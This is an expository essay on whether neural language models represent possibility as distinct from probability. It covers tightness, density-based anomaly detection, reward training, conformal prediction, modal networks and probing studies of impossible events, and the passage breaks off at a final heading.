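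In *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) call a model tight if endless text has probability zero. They prove that a model is tight exactly when its probabilities of stopping at each step, given that it gets that far, either include a 1 or have an infinite sum. The probabilities in the example above sum to about 0.64, so that model isn't tight. If it stopped at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) instead, the sum would be infinite, and the probability that it was still writing after n steps would be 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. So a model can be tight even if its stopping probability shrinks towards zero, as long as it shrinks slowly enough.

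Du and colleagues also prove that every Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, is tight. The numbers inside a Transformer of fixed depth stay within fixed limits however long the text is, so the end marker's score can't fall arbitrarily far below the others. Softmax then gives the end marker at least some fixed positive probability c at every step. The probability that the text hasn't ended after n steps is therefore at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. But c may be small, so a tight model can still produce very long texts. Some older recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary, are not tight.

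Truncation removes this guarantee because it can drop the end marker. Finlayson and colleagues report that after ten repetitions of "The feeling!", GPT-2 gives "The" a probability of 0.95. Top-p with p = 0.9 then keeps only "The". If the next token in the repeated phrase has a probability of at least 0.9 at every later step, the text repeats forever with probability 1. In practice, programs usually stop at a maximum length, which rules out endless text but also every finite text longer than the limit.

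### Exact images and densities

Some neural networks model images, sounds or measurements as lists of real numbers. In such a continuous model, every exact image has probability zero, just like every exact number in the interval from 0 to 1. The model instead gives each image a density, which measures probability per unit of volume around it.

Density depends on the choice of coordinates and probability does not, so a high density doesn't imply a high probability. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record z = x² instead, the density of z is 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. Two points with equal density in x now differ by a factor of nine. But the interval from 0.1 to 0.2 in x corresponds to the interval from 0.01 to 0.04 in z, and both have probability 0.1.

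Engineers often detect anomalies by training a model on normal data and flagging any input to which it assigns a low density. This method can fail badly. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles have not recognised pictures of house numbers as unusual. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that even a perfect model would not solve the problem, which many researchers had blamed on inaccurate models. If a density is continuous and positive everywhere, a reversible change of coordinates can give the points almost any other pattern of positive densities. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

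Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this with an image of randomly coloured pixels. About one pixel in a thousand is white and almost all the others are shades of black, so the white pixels stand out. But white and black pixels have the same density, because the black shades are spread over a thousand times as much of the colour space. A rule that flags low-density pixels picks out only a particular dark grey that most viewers wouldn't notice.

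In practice, deep density models rarely give an image a density of exactly zero. As Le Lan and Dinh note, these models spread some probability over the whole space of inputs, and adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. A density of zero at a single point wouldn't show whether that image is impossible, because changing a density at one point changes no probabilities.

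Le Lan and Dinh consider it more promising to divide the density by that of a second, "background" distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose the background, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like. Another option is to use the probabilities of regions instead of densities, but then the answer depends on how someone divides up the space. Digital images already involve such a division, since each colour value is usually one of 256 levels, so there are finitely many images of a given size. A model that assigns probabilities to these images directly, for example through softmax, gives each one a probability above zero.

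## Do neural networks compute only conditional probability?

Softmax gives every finite text a positive probability, so a language model's support can't separate the possible from the impossible. Someone might conclude that these networks deal only in conditional probability and don't represent possibility at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards a network for matching the conditional distribution of its data.
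2. So the network's output estimates conditional probabilities.
3. Possibility is not a function of probability.
4. So the network does not represent possibility.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) comes close. Shanahan argues that someone who prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text, not who that person was. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, just as "the Shire" is a good answer for where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed. The first is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel, but Shanahan says this difference doesn't show in what the model does. His argument concerns truth and knowledge rather than possibility, but it also starts from the fact that the output is only about words.

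### What training rewards

Step 1 is correct for the pretraining of language models. Suppose that "six" follows "The die came up" in 30 per cent of the cases in the training text. If a model gives "six" probability q and we lump all the other tokens together, its average loss is

−0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q).

The expected loss is about 0.76 at q = 0.1 and 0.69 at q = 0.5. It is lowest, at about 0.61, when q = 0.3, so the model does best by matching the frequency in the data. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) accordingly describes the result of pretraining as an approximation to the conditional distribution of language given its context.

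Not every training objective rewards a network for estimating conditional probabilities. A network trained to predict tomorrow's temperature by minimising its squared error outputs an average, not a probability. Developers also rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. They first adjust its weights using human ratings or automatic checks of its answers. Shanahan wrote in 2022 that such a model still describes the distribution of human language, only "slightly perturbed". That description doesn't fit models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls the dominant way to train reasoning models. In the simplest form of this method, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is valid and 0 otherwise.

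Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses an example with five possible outputs, of which the first three are valid:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretrained model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| pretrained model, given validity | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distributions in the last two rows both earn an average reward of 1, as does any other way of dividing the probability among A, B and C, so the reward alone doesn't give the network a distribution to match.

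Many developers add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. The best distribution then multiplies the pretrained probability of each valid output by e^(1/β) and rescales the total to one. In this example, the output is valid 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 99.3 per cent of the time if β is 0.2. As β shrinks towards zero, the distribution approaches the second row, which is still a conditional probability: the ratio formula gives it from the pretrained model, on the condition that the checker accepts the output.

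In practice, a network may not be able to produce that ideal distribution with any setting of its weights. Dymetman shows that a small β then favours the candidate distribution that is valid most often, even if it is far from the ideal. In the example, a distribution that is valid 98 per cent of the time and gives C a probability of 0.88 beats one that is close to the second row but valid only 93 per cent of the time. This may explain why reasoning models often become more likely to succeed on the first attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts, sometimes even less likely than the pretrained model. After such training, the 0.88 estimates neither how often people write C nor how likely C is to be correct, so step 2 fails as well.

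A yes-or-no reward resembles possibility more than probability, because it divides outputs into permitted and excluded ones. But if A, B and C are all permitted, a network that always produces A still receives the full reward, and its output does not show that B and C were also permitted.

### From the output to the inside of the network

Steps 1 and 2 roughly hold for pretrained models. Step 3 is true in general, since deleting the number 0.5 from the uniform model changes what is possible without changing any probability that matters. But it needs more care for texts, because there are only countably many finite texts. *An exposition of possibility and probability* (2022) points out that when there are only countably many outcomes, we can avoid possible events with probability zero. If impossible texts also got probability zero, probabilities could determine which texts are possible.

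Softmax prevents this by giving positive probability to impossible outcomes too. Even a model that matched the data perfectly would give some impossible outcomes positive probability, because people write things that can't be true. Step 3 therefore holds for language models, though for a different reason than for a random point on a line.

Step 4 is the weakest. The earlier steps are about the network's output, but a network also computes many intermediate numbers, and those may represent something other than conditional probabilities. Similarly, a weather forecaster who publishes only a percentage may have worked it out from a map of warm and cold fronts.

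Suppose a network learns to predict the next move from written records of chess games. The rules forbid castling while in check, so a network with a low loss must give castling a very low probability in those positions. It could work out from the earlier moves whether the king is in check, or it could rely on rough cues, such as how often players castle after similar recent moves. Both methods lower the loss to the extent that they predict well, so a low loss doesn't show whether the network represents which moves are legal. To find out, someone has to test it on unusual positions or examine its internal activations.

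In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski accept that engineers build language models by training them to predict the next token, but deny that this makes the models "just" next-token predictors. In 2022, Shanahan allowed that training might produce unexpected internal mechanisms, but argued that these can't be sensitive to whether a sentence is true, because the bare model has nothing outside the text to check it against. This is a serious objection to calling the mechanisms beliefs, but a much weaker reason to think they can't represent possibilities, since the record of a chess game contains everything needed to work out which moves are legal. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says that he never meant to endorse the reductionist view, and that his concern was when it is appropriate to use words like "belief".

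### Conditional probabilities without a denominator

Language models also differ from the textbook account of conditional probability. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) defines the probability of a second token given the first by the ratio formula, and rules out conditioning on an impossible event. A trained network instead takes a context and returns a distribution for the next token without dividing by the probability of the context. Multiplying the successive next-token probabilities then gives the probability of a whole text.

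This makes no difference with the full softmax output, because every context has positive probability, but it matters once a program truncates the output. With top-p at p = 0.95, GPT-2 can continue "My name" only with "is". So the program writes "My name was" with probability zero, and the ratio formula gives 0/0 for whatever comes next. But a user can still type "My name was", and the network returns a distribution as usual.

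This looks like the primitive conditional probability that Hájek recommends. No published work seems to draw the comparison, but it is fairly accurate. If the conditions are all events of the form "the text begins with s", where s is any string of tokens, then Rényi's three rules hold, because the probability of getting from a short beginning to a longer one is the product of the probabilities of the steps in between.

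Popper functions also require that any event containing a permitted condition be a permitted condition itself. The event "the text begins with 'My name was' or 'My name isn'" contains a permitted condition, but the program gives no distribution for it. Both beginnings have probability zero, so the ratio formula can't determine their relative probability. An engineer could go back to the network's untruncated probabilities, 0.0012 for "was" and 0.00077 for "isn", and conclude that "was" has a probability of about 61 per cent given this event. The untruncated model would then serve as the second measure in a sequence, as in the example of the coin that lands on its edge. But the engineer would be choosing that measure, since nothing in the program requires it.

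The comparison also raises a problem for step 2. If a context has probability zero under the data distribution, the ratio formula defines no conditional distribution given that context, so there is nothing for the network's output to estimate. The network still returns a distribution for that context, but training barely constrains it.

More importantly, a language model conditions on texts, not propositions. "Ann is taller than Bob" and "Bob is shorter than Ann" express the same proposition, so a Popper function over propositions has to treat them as one condition, but a language model may continue them differently. A language model also returns a distribution after "The die shows a six and does not show a six", whereas a Popper function either excludes that condition or gives everything probability 1 under it. Because a language model returns a distribution after any text, getting one is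 no evidence that what the text describes is possible.

### Conformal prediction

Some systems do output something closer to a list of possibilities. The best-known method, conformal prediction, turns an existing model's output into a set of answers that have not been ruled out. Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026).

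Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, foxes and dogs. An engineer sets aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in the training and gives each one a misfit score, such as one minus the softmax probability of its correct label. For a new photograph, she tries out each label in turn and calculates its misfit score. In the version that Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, use, the p-value of a label is

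(1 + the number of the 99 scores that are at least as high) / 100.

Suppose the p-values are 0.62 for "cat", 0.08 for "fox" and 0.01 for "dog". Then 61 of the 99 photographs fit their own labels no better than the new photograph fits "cat", and seven fit theirs no better than it fits "fox". All 99 fit their own labels better than the new photograph fits "dog". If the engineer accepts an error level of 5 per cent, she keeps the labels with p-values above 0.05, which are "cat" and "fox".

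The set leaves out the correct label at most 5 per cent of the time if the new photograph and the 99 others are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The correct label's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so its p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds even if the network is bad, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. But the 5 per cent limit applies to the average over photographs, so the error rate for foxes alone, or for one particular photograph, could be much higher.

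A label is excluded here if it fails a statistical test of whether its score could plausibly belong with the others, as *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) explains. "Dog" fails because its misfit would be the worst of the 100. That doesn't make it impossible for the animal to be a dog, and the result depends on the error level. At 10 per cent the engineer would also exclude "fox", and at 0.5 per cent she would keep all three labels. With 99 photographs, no p-value can be below 0.01, so every label is kept at any error level below 1 per cent.

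The three p-values add up to 0.71, so they aren't probabilities. Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, propose treating such p-values as degrees of possibility, where an event's possibility is the highest p-value among its outcomes. "Fox or dog" then has possibility 0.08.

Cella and Martin want this reading because it extends the guarantee from prediction sets to every event. They ask that an event which turns out to be true should get a value of 5 per cent or less at most 5 per cent of the time, and similarly for other levels. Taking the maximum achieves this. If the animal is a fox, every event that includes "fox" has a possibility at least as high as that of "fox", so it can get a low value only if "fox" does. They argue that no single probability distribution can meet this standard for all events unless it uses the unknown true distribution.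 They also tested the weaker guarantee for prediction sets in a simulation, using 90 per cent intervals from a flexible Bayesian model. With 20 observations, the intervals contained the next value 88 per cent of the time for data from a normal distribution, but only 73 per cent for data from a Cauchy distribution, which often produces extreme values.

Possibility theory requires at least one outcome to have degree 1, but the highest p-value here is 0.62, so Chau and colleagues raise it to 1 and leave the others unchanged. The resulting degrees allow any probability distribution that gives "dog" at most 0.01 and "fox or dog" at most 0.08, so "cat" must have at least 0.92.

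The adjustment can hide useful information. For a photograph of a teapot, all three p-values might be below 0.05, and the empty set would indicate that none of the labels fits. After the adjustment, one of the labels is fully possible. *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore treats this step as separate from conformal prediction. Choosing one of the permitted distributions would require another assumption. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) points out that conformal sets can be turned into a single distribution in more than one way.

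Conformal prediction doesn't refute the claim that the network itself computes conditional probabilities. The possibilities come from a calculation that the engineer adds afterwards, which takes the network's probabilities as input.

### Possibilistic, credal and modal networks

*Π-NeSy* (2025) also starts from softmax probabilities. In one example, a network takes an image of a handwritten digit and assigns a probability to each of the ten digits. The system then converts these probabilities into degrees of possibility and applies a set of rules based on possibility theory. The recipe for frequencies from Dubois and colleagues would turn probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 into degrees of 1, 0.3 and 0.1. A degree of zero excludes a digit, but this recipe gives a degree of zero only when the probability is zero. Softmax never gives a probability of zero, so outright exclusions have to come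 from the rules.

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, like the one that Chau and colleagues derive from the p-values. "Credal network" usually refers to a diagram of variables and their dependencies, not a neural network. *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance* (2017) defines the conditional probabilities in such a diagram directly, so conditioning on a null event causes no difficulty. But neural networks can be credal too. *CreINNs* (Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight with an interval, so the network outputs a lower and an upper probability for each class. The network excludes a class completely only if the class's upper probability is zero, which means that every distribution in the set gives it probability zero.

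In *Modal Logical Neural Networks*, Sulc (2025) builds "possibly" and "necessarily" into a neural network. The network has a finite set of worlds, which might stand for different agents or moments in time. It stores a lower and an upper limit, from 0 to 1, on how true each statement is in each world. Another set of numbers specifies how accessible each world is from each of the others.

To find the upper limit for "possibly rain", the network adds each world's accessibility to its upper limit for rain and subtracts 1. It then takes a smooth approximation of the highest result. Suppose one world has accessibility 1 and an upper limit of 0.3 for rain, and another has accessibility 0.8 and an upper limit of 0.9. The results are 0.3 and 0.7, so "possibly rain" gets about 0.7. If the second world's accessibility falls to 0.2, its result drops to 0.1 and "possibly rain" falls to about 0.3. "Necessarily"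 depends instead on the accessible world where the statement is least true.

Sulc's network excludes a statement p by giving "possibly p" a low upper limit. The network then lowers the upper limit of p in every accessible world. If a lower limit ends up above the corresponding upper limit, the two limits contradict each other, and training penalises this.

Users can fix the accessibility between worlds in advance or let training adjust it. If training adjusts it, the network can remove a contradiction by cutting off access to the world that causes it. This flexibility means that a world can become inaccessible even though nothing rules it out. Sulc tried to limit this with extra penalties, such as one for worlds that are not accessible from themselves. That penalty discourages violations but does not prevent them. In one synthetic test, the average violation was still 0.46 at the highest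 setting.

Sulc also claims that the limits are correct bounds on probabilities, but the proof wrongly assumes that the probability that a statement is true in all accessible worlds equals its lowest probability in any one of them. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two fully accessible worlds has rain. Rain has probability 1/2 in each world, but it never rains in both, so "necessarily rain" has probability zero, but the network's lower limit for it would be about 0.43 at the default settings. Taking the minimum is the right rule for a necessity measure, and the neurons make more sense as an implementation of possibility theory than as a way to bound probabilities.

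### Producing valid text without the right probabilities

In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan asked whether a machine could learn to produce valid text without estimating any probabilities. In their model, a language is an infinite set of strings. An opponent chooses one language from a list the learner also has, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner has to produce a new one. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the language. The opponent doesn't choose strings at random, so there is no distribution to match.

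Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that some learner succeeds for every such list, even an infinite one. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that identifying the language, which seems a similar task, is often impossible. For example, suppose the strings are replaced by whole numbers and the candidates are "all whole numbers, positive and negative", "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on. Any finite collection of numbers fits the first candidate and infinitely many of the others, so the opponent can always prevent the learner from settling on the right one. But the learner can always produce a valid new number by adding one to the highest it has seen.

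In the general method, the learner goes through more and more of the list of candidate languages. It keeps a candidate only if that candidate contains every string seen so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. The true language eventually passes this test. Any later candidate that passes must lie inside the true language, so the learner can safely take its next string from the last candidate it kept.

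This learner may leave out much of the language. In the example with numbers, it never produces a number lower than those it has already seen. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that for many lists a broad class of learners can't both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language. The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees examples marked as invalid. Without them, it sees only permitted strings, and no number of those shows that another string is forbidden. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a compromise in a learner that eventually produces only valid strings but still covers a positive proportion of the language.

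*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, examines why pretrained models state falsehoods. They divide the plausible outputs into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They then consider the easier task of judging whether a given output is valid. Half the test cases come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting outputs to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.

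This classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It may accept some errors, but each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce the accepted errors at least as often as they turn up among random errors. It may also reject valid outputs. All the rejected valid outputs together have a probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, which is small if there are far more errors than valid outputs. If the model is calibrated, meaning here that it gives the rejected outputs about the same total probability as the data do, the rest of that probability must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives

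error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ measures the failure of calibration. If the classifier misjudges 10 per cent of the test cases and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20 per cent of what the model writes is false.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a classifier. Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once.

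A model could avoid these errors by always writing the same true sentence, but it would then be badly calibrated. Matching a distribution is therefore a different aim from producing only valid text, and pretraining rewards matching the distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to correct this because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score. They suggest stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.75 the deduction is three points, and an answer with a 75 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as "I don't know". A system that maximised its expected score would answer only when its confidence was above the threshold, much as belief requires confidence above a threshold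 under the Lockean thesis.

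## Can language models tell the impossible from the improbable?

A low loss on records of chess games doesn't show whether a network represents which moves are legal. Researchers have studied this with a simpler game, Othello, whose rules define exactly which moves are possible. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. Everyday events are harder to test because no set of rules defines which ones are possible, and a model's probabilities for sentences depend on much more than whether the events they describe could happen.

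### Legal moves and valid turns

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published Othello-GPT, a small language model whose tokens are squares of the Othello board. They trained it on lists of moves, without giving it the board state or the rules. In the larger of their two datasets, a program had picked each move at random from the legal ones. Black has four legal opening moves, so each has probability 1/4 in this data and every other square has probability zero. Softmax can't output exact zeros, but a model that matches the data closely still gives legal moves far higher probabilities than illegal ones. The move Othello-GPT gave the highest probability was almost always legal.

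Li and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activations. After a series of moves, the probes could identify which squares were empty and the colour of the disc on each of the others. When the researchers altered the activations to match a slightly different board, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on that board. This is good evidence that the network used its record of the board and wasn't just relying on which moves tend to follow each other. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a simpler version of this record. Their probes classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white.

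In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed a next turn that a driver could make. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from a model's routes included streets that don't exist, and the model performed badly when detours forced it off its planned route.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose drivers can turn left, turn right or go straight on at every junction in a city, except that one junction in a hundred has no left turn. A program with no map picks one of these three moves at random, wherever it is. Its move is invalid only when it picks "left" at a junction with no left turn. If it visits all junctions equally often, this happens once in 300 moves, so 99.7 per cent of its moves are valid.

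A better test compares whole routes. Two routes that end at the same junction should allow exactly the same continuations, while routes that end at different junctions will usually differ in at least one. Vafa and colleagues based their tests on this idea, and models that did well on single turns often failed them.

Both experiments used networks trained for one narrow task, so they are weak evidence about a general-purpose model of 2026. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and concludes that language models encode the state of simplified worlds reasonably well but have struggled with more complex ones. It adds that a model of the world must represent the principles that determine what can happen next, as well as the world's current state.

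### Four kinds of event

For everyday events, Lepori and colleagues use four categories, which they illustrate with ways of chilling a drink:

- Using ice is probable, because it is possible and common.
- Using snow is improbable, because it is possible but uncommon.
- Using fire is impossible, because it violates a law of nature.
- Using yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence contains a conceptual mistake. "Yesterday" isn't the kind of thing that anyone could use to chill a drink, whatever the laws of nature were.

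"Impossible" here means physically impossible. The inconceivable category is harder to match with the kinds of possibility philosophers distinguish, because it isn't clear that an inconceivable sentence describes any event.

The descriptions come from a 2025 study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, who built them from 70 items. They asked 149 people to sort the descriptions into categories and another 50 to rate how likely the events were. The first group sorted impossible and inconceivable events into different categories, but the second rated them about equally unlikely, averaging 5.0 and 4.2 out of 100.

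Ratings of likelihood therefore miss a distinction that people readily make, much as a probability of zero doesn't distinguish an endless run of heads from a square circle. The parallel is only partial, because an endless run of heads is possible, but a drink can't be chilled with either fire or yesterday. The study also doesn't establish whether people see inconceivable events as a separate category or as an extreme case of impossible ones.

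Hu, Sosa and Ullman also calculated string probabilities with GPT-2 and Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. On average, these probabilities differed across the four categories, including the two that people had rated alike. A string probability isn't the probability of an event, so this result doesn't show that the models assign inconceivable events a lower probability than impossible ones.

People write "it rained" much more often than "precipitation occurred", although both describe the same event. They also tend to write about what is interesting rather than what is common. Lepori and colleagues note that text on the internet over-represents unlikely events and includes a lot of fantasy and nonsense. A string can have a low probability because the event it describes is impossible, because the event is too dull to mention, or because the wording is unusual.

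Comparing sentences that differ in only one word removes some of these influences. "Someone chilled a drink using fire" and "Someone chilled a drink using snow" have the same length and grammar. But "fire" and "snow" still differ in how common they are and how often they appear near words like "chilled".

### When the impossible word fits the topic

In 2023 Carina Kauf and colleagues tested language models on pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so the models couldn't succeed just by giving common words a higher probability. They were good at giving the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, but worse at ranking two possible events by plausibility.

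Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, point out that a model could choose the right sentence in tests of this kind by recognising what is typical. A teacher buying a laptop, for example, is typical as well as possible. They argue that possibility matters most in unusual situations, where typicality doesn't show what is possible.

To separate the two, they took English sentences from an earlier experiment on human readers and varied the last word. One sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the", and the possible endings are:

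- "doctor", which is typical and related to the topic
- "patient", which is less typical but still related
- "guest", which is less typical and unrelated.

The impossible endings are "medication", which is related, and "stamp", which isn't. Both are impossible because only a living being can discover something. A model was correct on a pair of endings if it gave the possible sentence the higher string probability, so random guessing would be correct half the time.

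Each English comparison used 154 pairs of sentences, and each Mandarin comparison used 57. Michaelov and colleagues say they tested 35 models, although their table of English scores lists 40. All were base models, which have had only pretraining. The results for three of them show the pattern, with the percentage of correct answers for each comparison:

| possible ending | impossible ending | BLOOM 560M | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
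|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 98.7 | 100 | 100 |
| doctor | medication | 89.0 | 98.1 | 93.5 |
| patient | stamp | 94.2 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| patient | medication | 78.1 | 79.4 | 72.9 |
| guest | stamp | 84.5 | 79.4 | 74.8 |
| guest | medication | 41.3 | 31.0 | 16.8 |

(The number after each name is its size in millions or billions of parameters, another word for weights.)

In the last row, the impossible word fits the topic and the possible word doesn't. The English models all scored between 17 and 43 per cent here, with an average of about 32. The 25 models that Michaelov and colleagues tested in Mandarin scored between 22 and 50 per cent. One Mandarin example compared a student who "hung" a maths problem, which is odd but possible, with a student who "baffled" one, which is impossible.

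A score of 17 per cent is much worse than guessing. Reversing all of Gemma 2 9B's answers would give a score of 83 per cent. The model must therefore be responding to something that tends to accompany impossibility in these pairs, and the obvious candidate is how closely the last word is related to the topic.

The table also contains evidence that possibility has some effect. Relatedness is roughly equal in two of the comparisons, since "patient" and "medication" are both related to the topic and "guest" and "stamp" are both unrelated. In these comparisons, the 40 models chose the possible sentence in about three-quarters of the pairs on average. Some of that success may come from typicality or word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues analysed these influences together and found that relatedness, typicality and frequency each made a difference when they held the others constant.

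Larger models didn't do better on the hardest comparison. Gemma 2 did much worse than the first generation of Gemma, the smallest BLOOM model beat the largest, and the Qwen 2.5 models show no clear trend. To study the effect of training, Michaelov and colleagues used Pythia, a set of models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. In the 1.4-billion-parameter version, accuracy for pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 67 to 90 per cent between an early stage and the end, while accuracy for pairs like "guest" and "medication" fell from 43 to 25 per cent. As training continued, the model seems to have relied more on relatedness, which usually helps to predict the next word.

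Topic also influences people's expectations. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a visitor to an art museum who waited in a long... The natural ending is "line". "Painting" and "toothbrush" make equally little sense, but readers anticipated "painting" more strongly. A reader who half expects "painting" still doesn't think anyone can wait in one. So topic can influence what people predict even when they know what is possible, and the same might be true of a language model.

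The experiment is also limited to one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. Such sentences can sometimes be read figuratively, although people in the original English study rated them as much less plausible than the possible ones. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested prediction rather than answers to questions, so their results don't show that any of these models would answer "yes" if asked whether a stamp can discover a cure.

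### Finding possibility in the activations

Lepori and colleagues looked for the distinction inside the network instead of in its output. They tested eleven models from four families, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with pairs of sentences from different categories, such as "Someone built a bridge out of steel" and "Someone built a bridge out of soup".

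When a model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Lepori and colleagues took the list for the full stop at the end of each sentence. They subtracted the list for the impossible sentence from the list for the probable one, and averaged the differences over many pairs of sentences. They call this average a modal difference vector. They made a separate vector for each pair of categories and chose the layer that worked best on sentences held back for this purpose.

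For example, suppose each sentence has a list of two numbers instead of thousands. If the lists are (3, 1) for chilling a drink with ice and (1, 2) for chilling it with fire, the difference is (2, −1). If the lists are (4, 2) for the steel bridge and (1, 1) for the soup bridge, the difference is (3, 1). The average of the two differences is (2.5, 0).

To classify a new pair, the method multiplies each sentence's numbers by the corresponding numbers in the vector and adds the results. Sentences with lists (2, 5) and (1, 7) score 5 and 2.5, so the method labels the first sentence probable. The second number in each list has no effect, because it didn't differ consistently between probable and impossible sentences in the original pairs.

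Lepori and colleagues built the vectors from Hu, Sosa and Ullman's descriptions and tested them on three other sets of sentences. This matters because a vector that works only on similar sentences might have picked up an accidental feature of them. For instance, the impossible events in the original set break laws of physics, while one of the new sets includes biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. In the version published in 2026, Lepori and colleagues add that the original descriptions in all four categories appear about equally often in ordinary text, so frequency is unlikely to explain the results.

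In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as string probabilities for every pair of categories in the new sets. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), an account of the research for general readers, reports that the vectors separated even the most similar categories, such as improbable and impossible events, with roughly 85 per cent accuracy. The vectors were less accurate in smaller models, where string probabilities sometimes did better.

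One of the new sets contained Michaelov and colleagues' English sentences. String probabilities were again systematically wrong when the topic favoured the wrong word, but the vectors were highly reliable. They also worked on Kauf and colleagues' reversed sentences about teachers and laptops.

The two papers use different labels for these sentences. Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible for medication to discover a cure, while Lepori and colleagues call it inconceivable, because the sentence breaks a rule about what kind of thing can discover something. By Lepori and colleagues' definitions, the impossible sentences belong to the category farthest from ordinary events, yet the models still gave them higher probabilities than the improbable ones. The failure of string probabilities on these pairs therefore isn't due to a subtle boundary between the improbable and the physically impossible.

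### How the three results fit together

The probabilities that language models assign to strings separate impossible from merely improbable events on average, but fail when other cues conflict with possibility. The models' activations contain a more reliable signal. These two findings are compatible if possibility is one of several influences on the output.

Suppose the logarithm of a sentence's probability falls by 3 if the event is impossible and by 4 if the last word is unrelated to the topic, and nothing else matters. The four endings then have these scores:

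| | related | unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| possible | doctor: 0 | guest: −4 |
| impossible | medication: −3 | stamp: −7 |

The possible endings average −2 and the impossible ones −5, so string probabilities separate the two categories on average, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman found. "Doctor" scores higher than both impossible endings, and "guest" scores higher than "stamp". But "guest" scores lower than "medication", just as the possible ending scores lower than the impossible one in most of Michaelov and colleagues' hardest pairs. If the network keeps the 3 and the 4 in separate parts of its activations, a vector that measures only the 3 will classify all four endings correctly.

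This model is far too simple, but it shows that a single string probability can hide information that the network has. It also explains why no threshold on string probability would separate the impossible from the improbable. A cut-off at −3.5 would wrongly reject "guest" and accept "medication", and no other cut-off could accept "guest" and reject "medication", because "guest" has the lower probability.

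The results weaken the argument that a network trained to estimate conditional probabilities can't represent possibility. Its activations can separate events by category more reliably than its output does. The network may still have acquired this distinction through statistical learning from text.

### What do the vectors measure?

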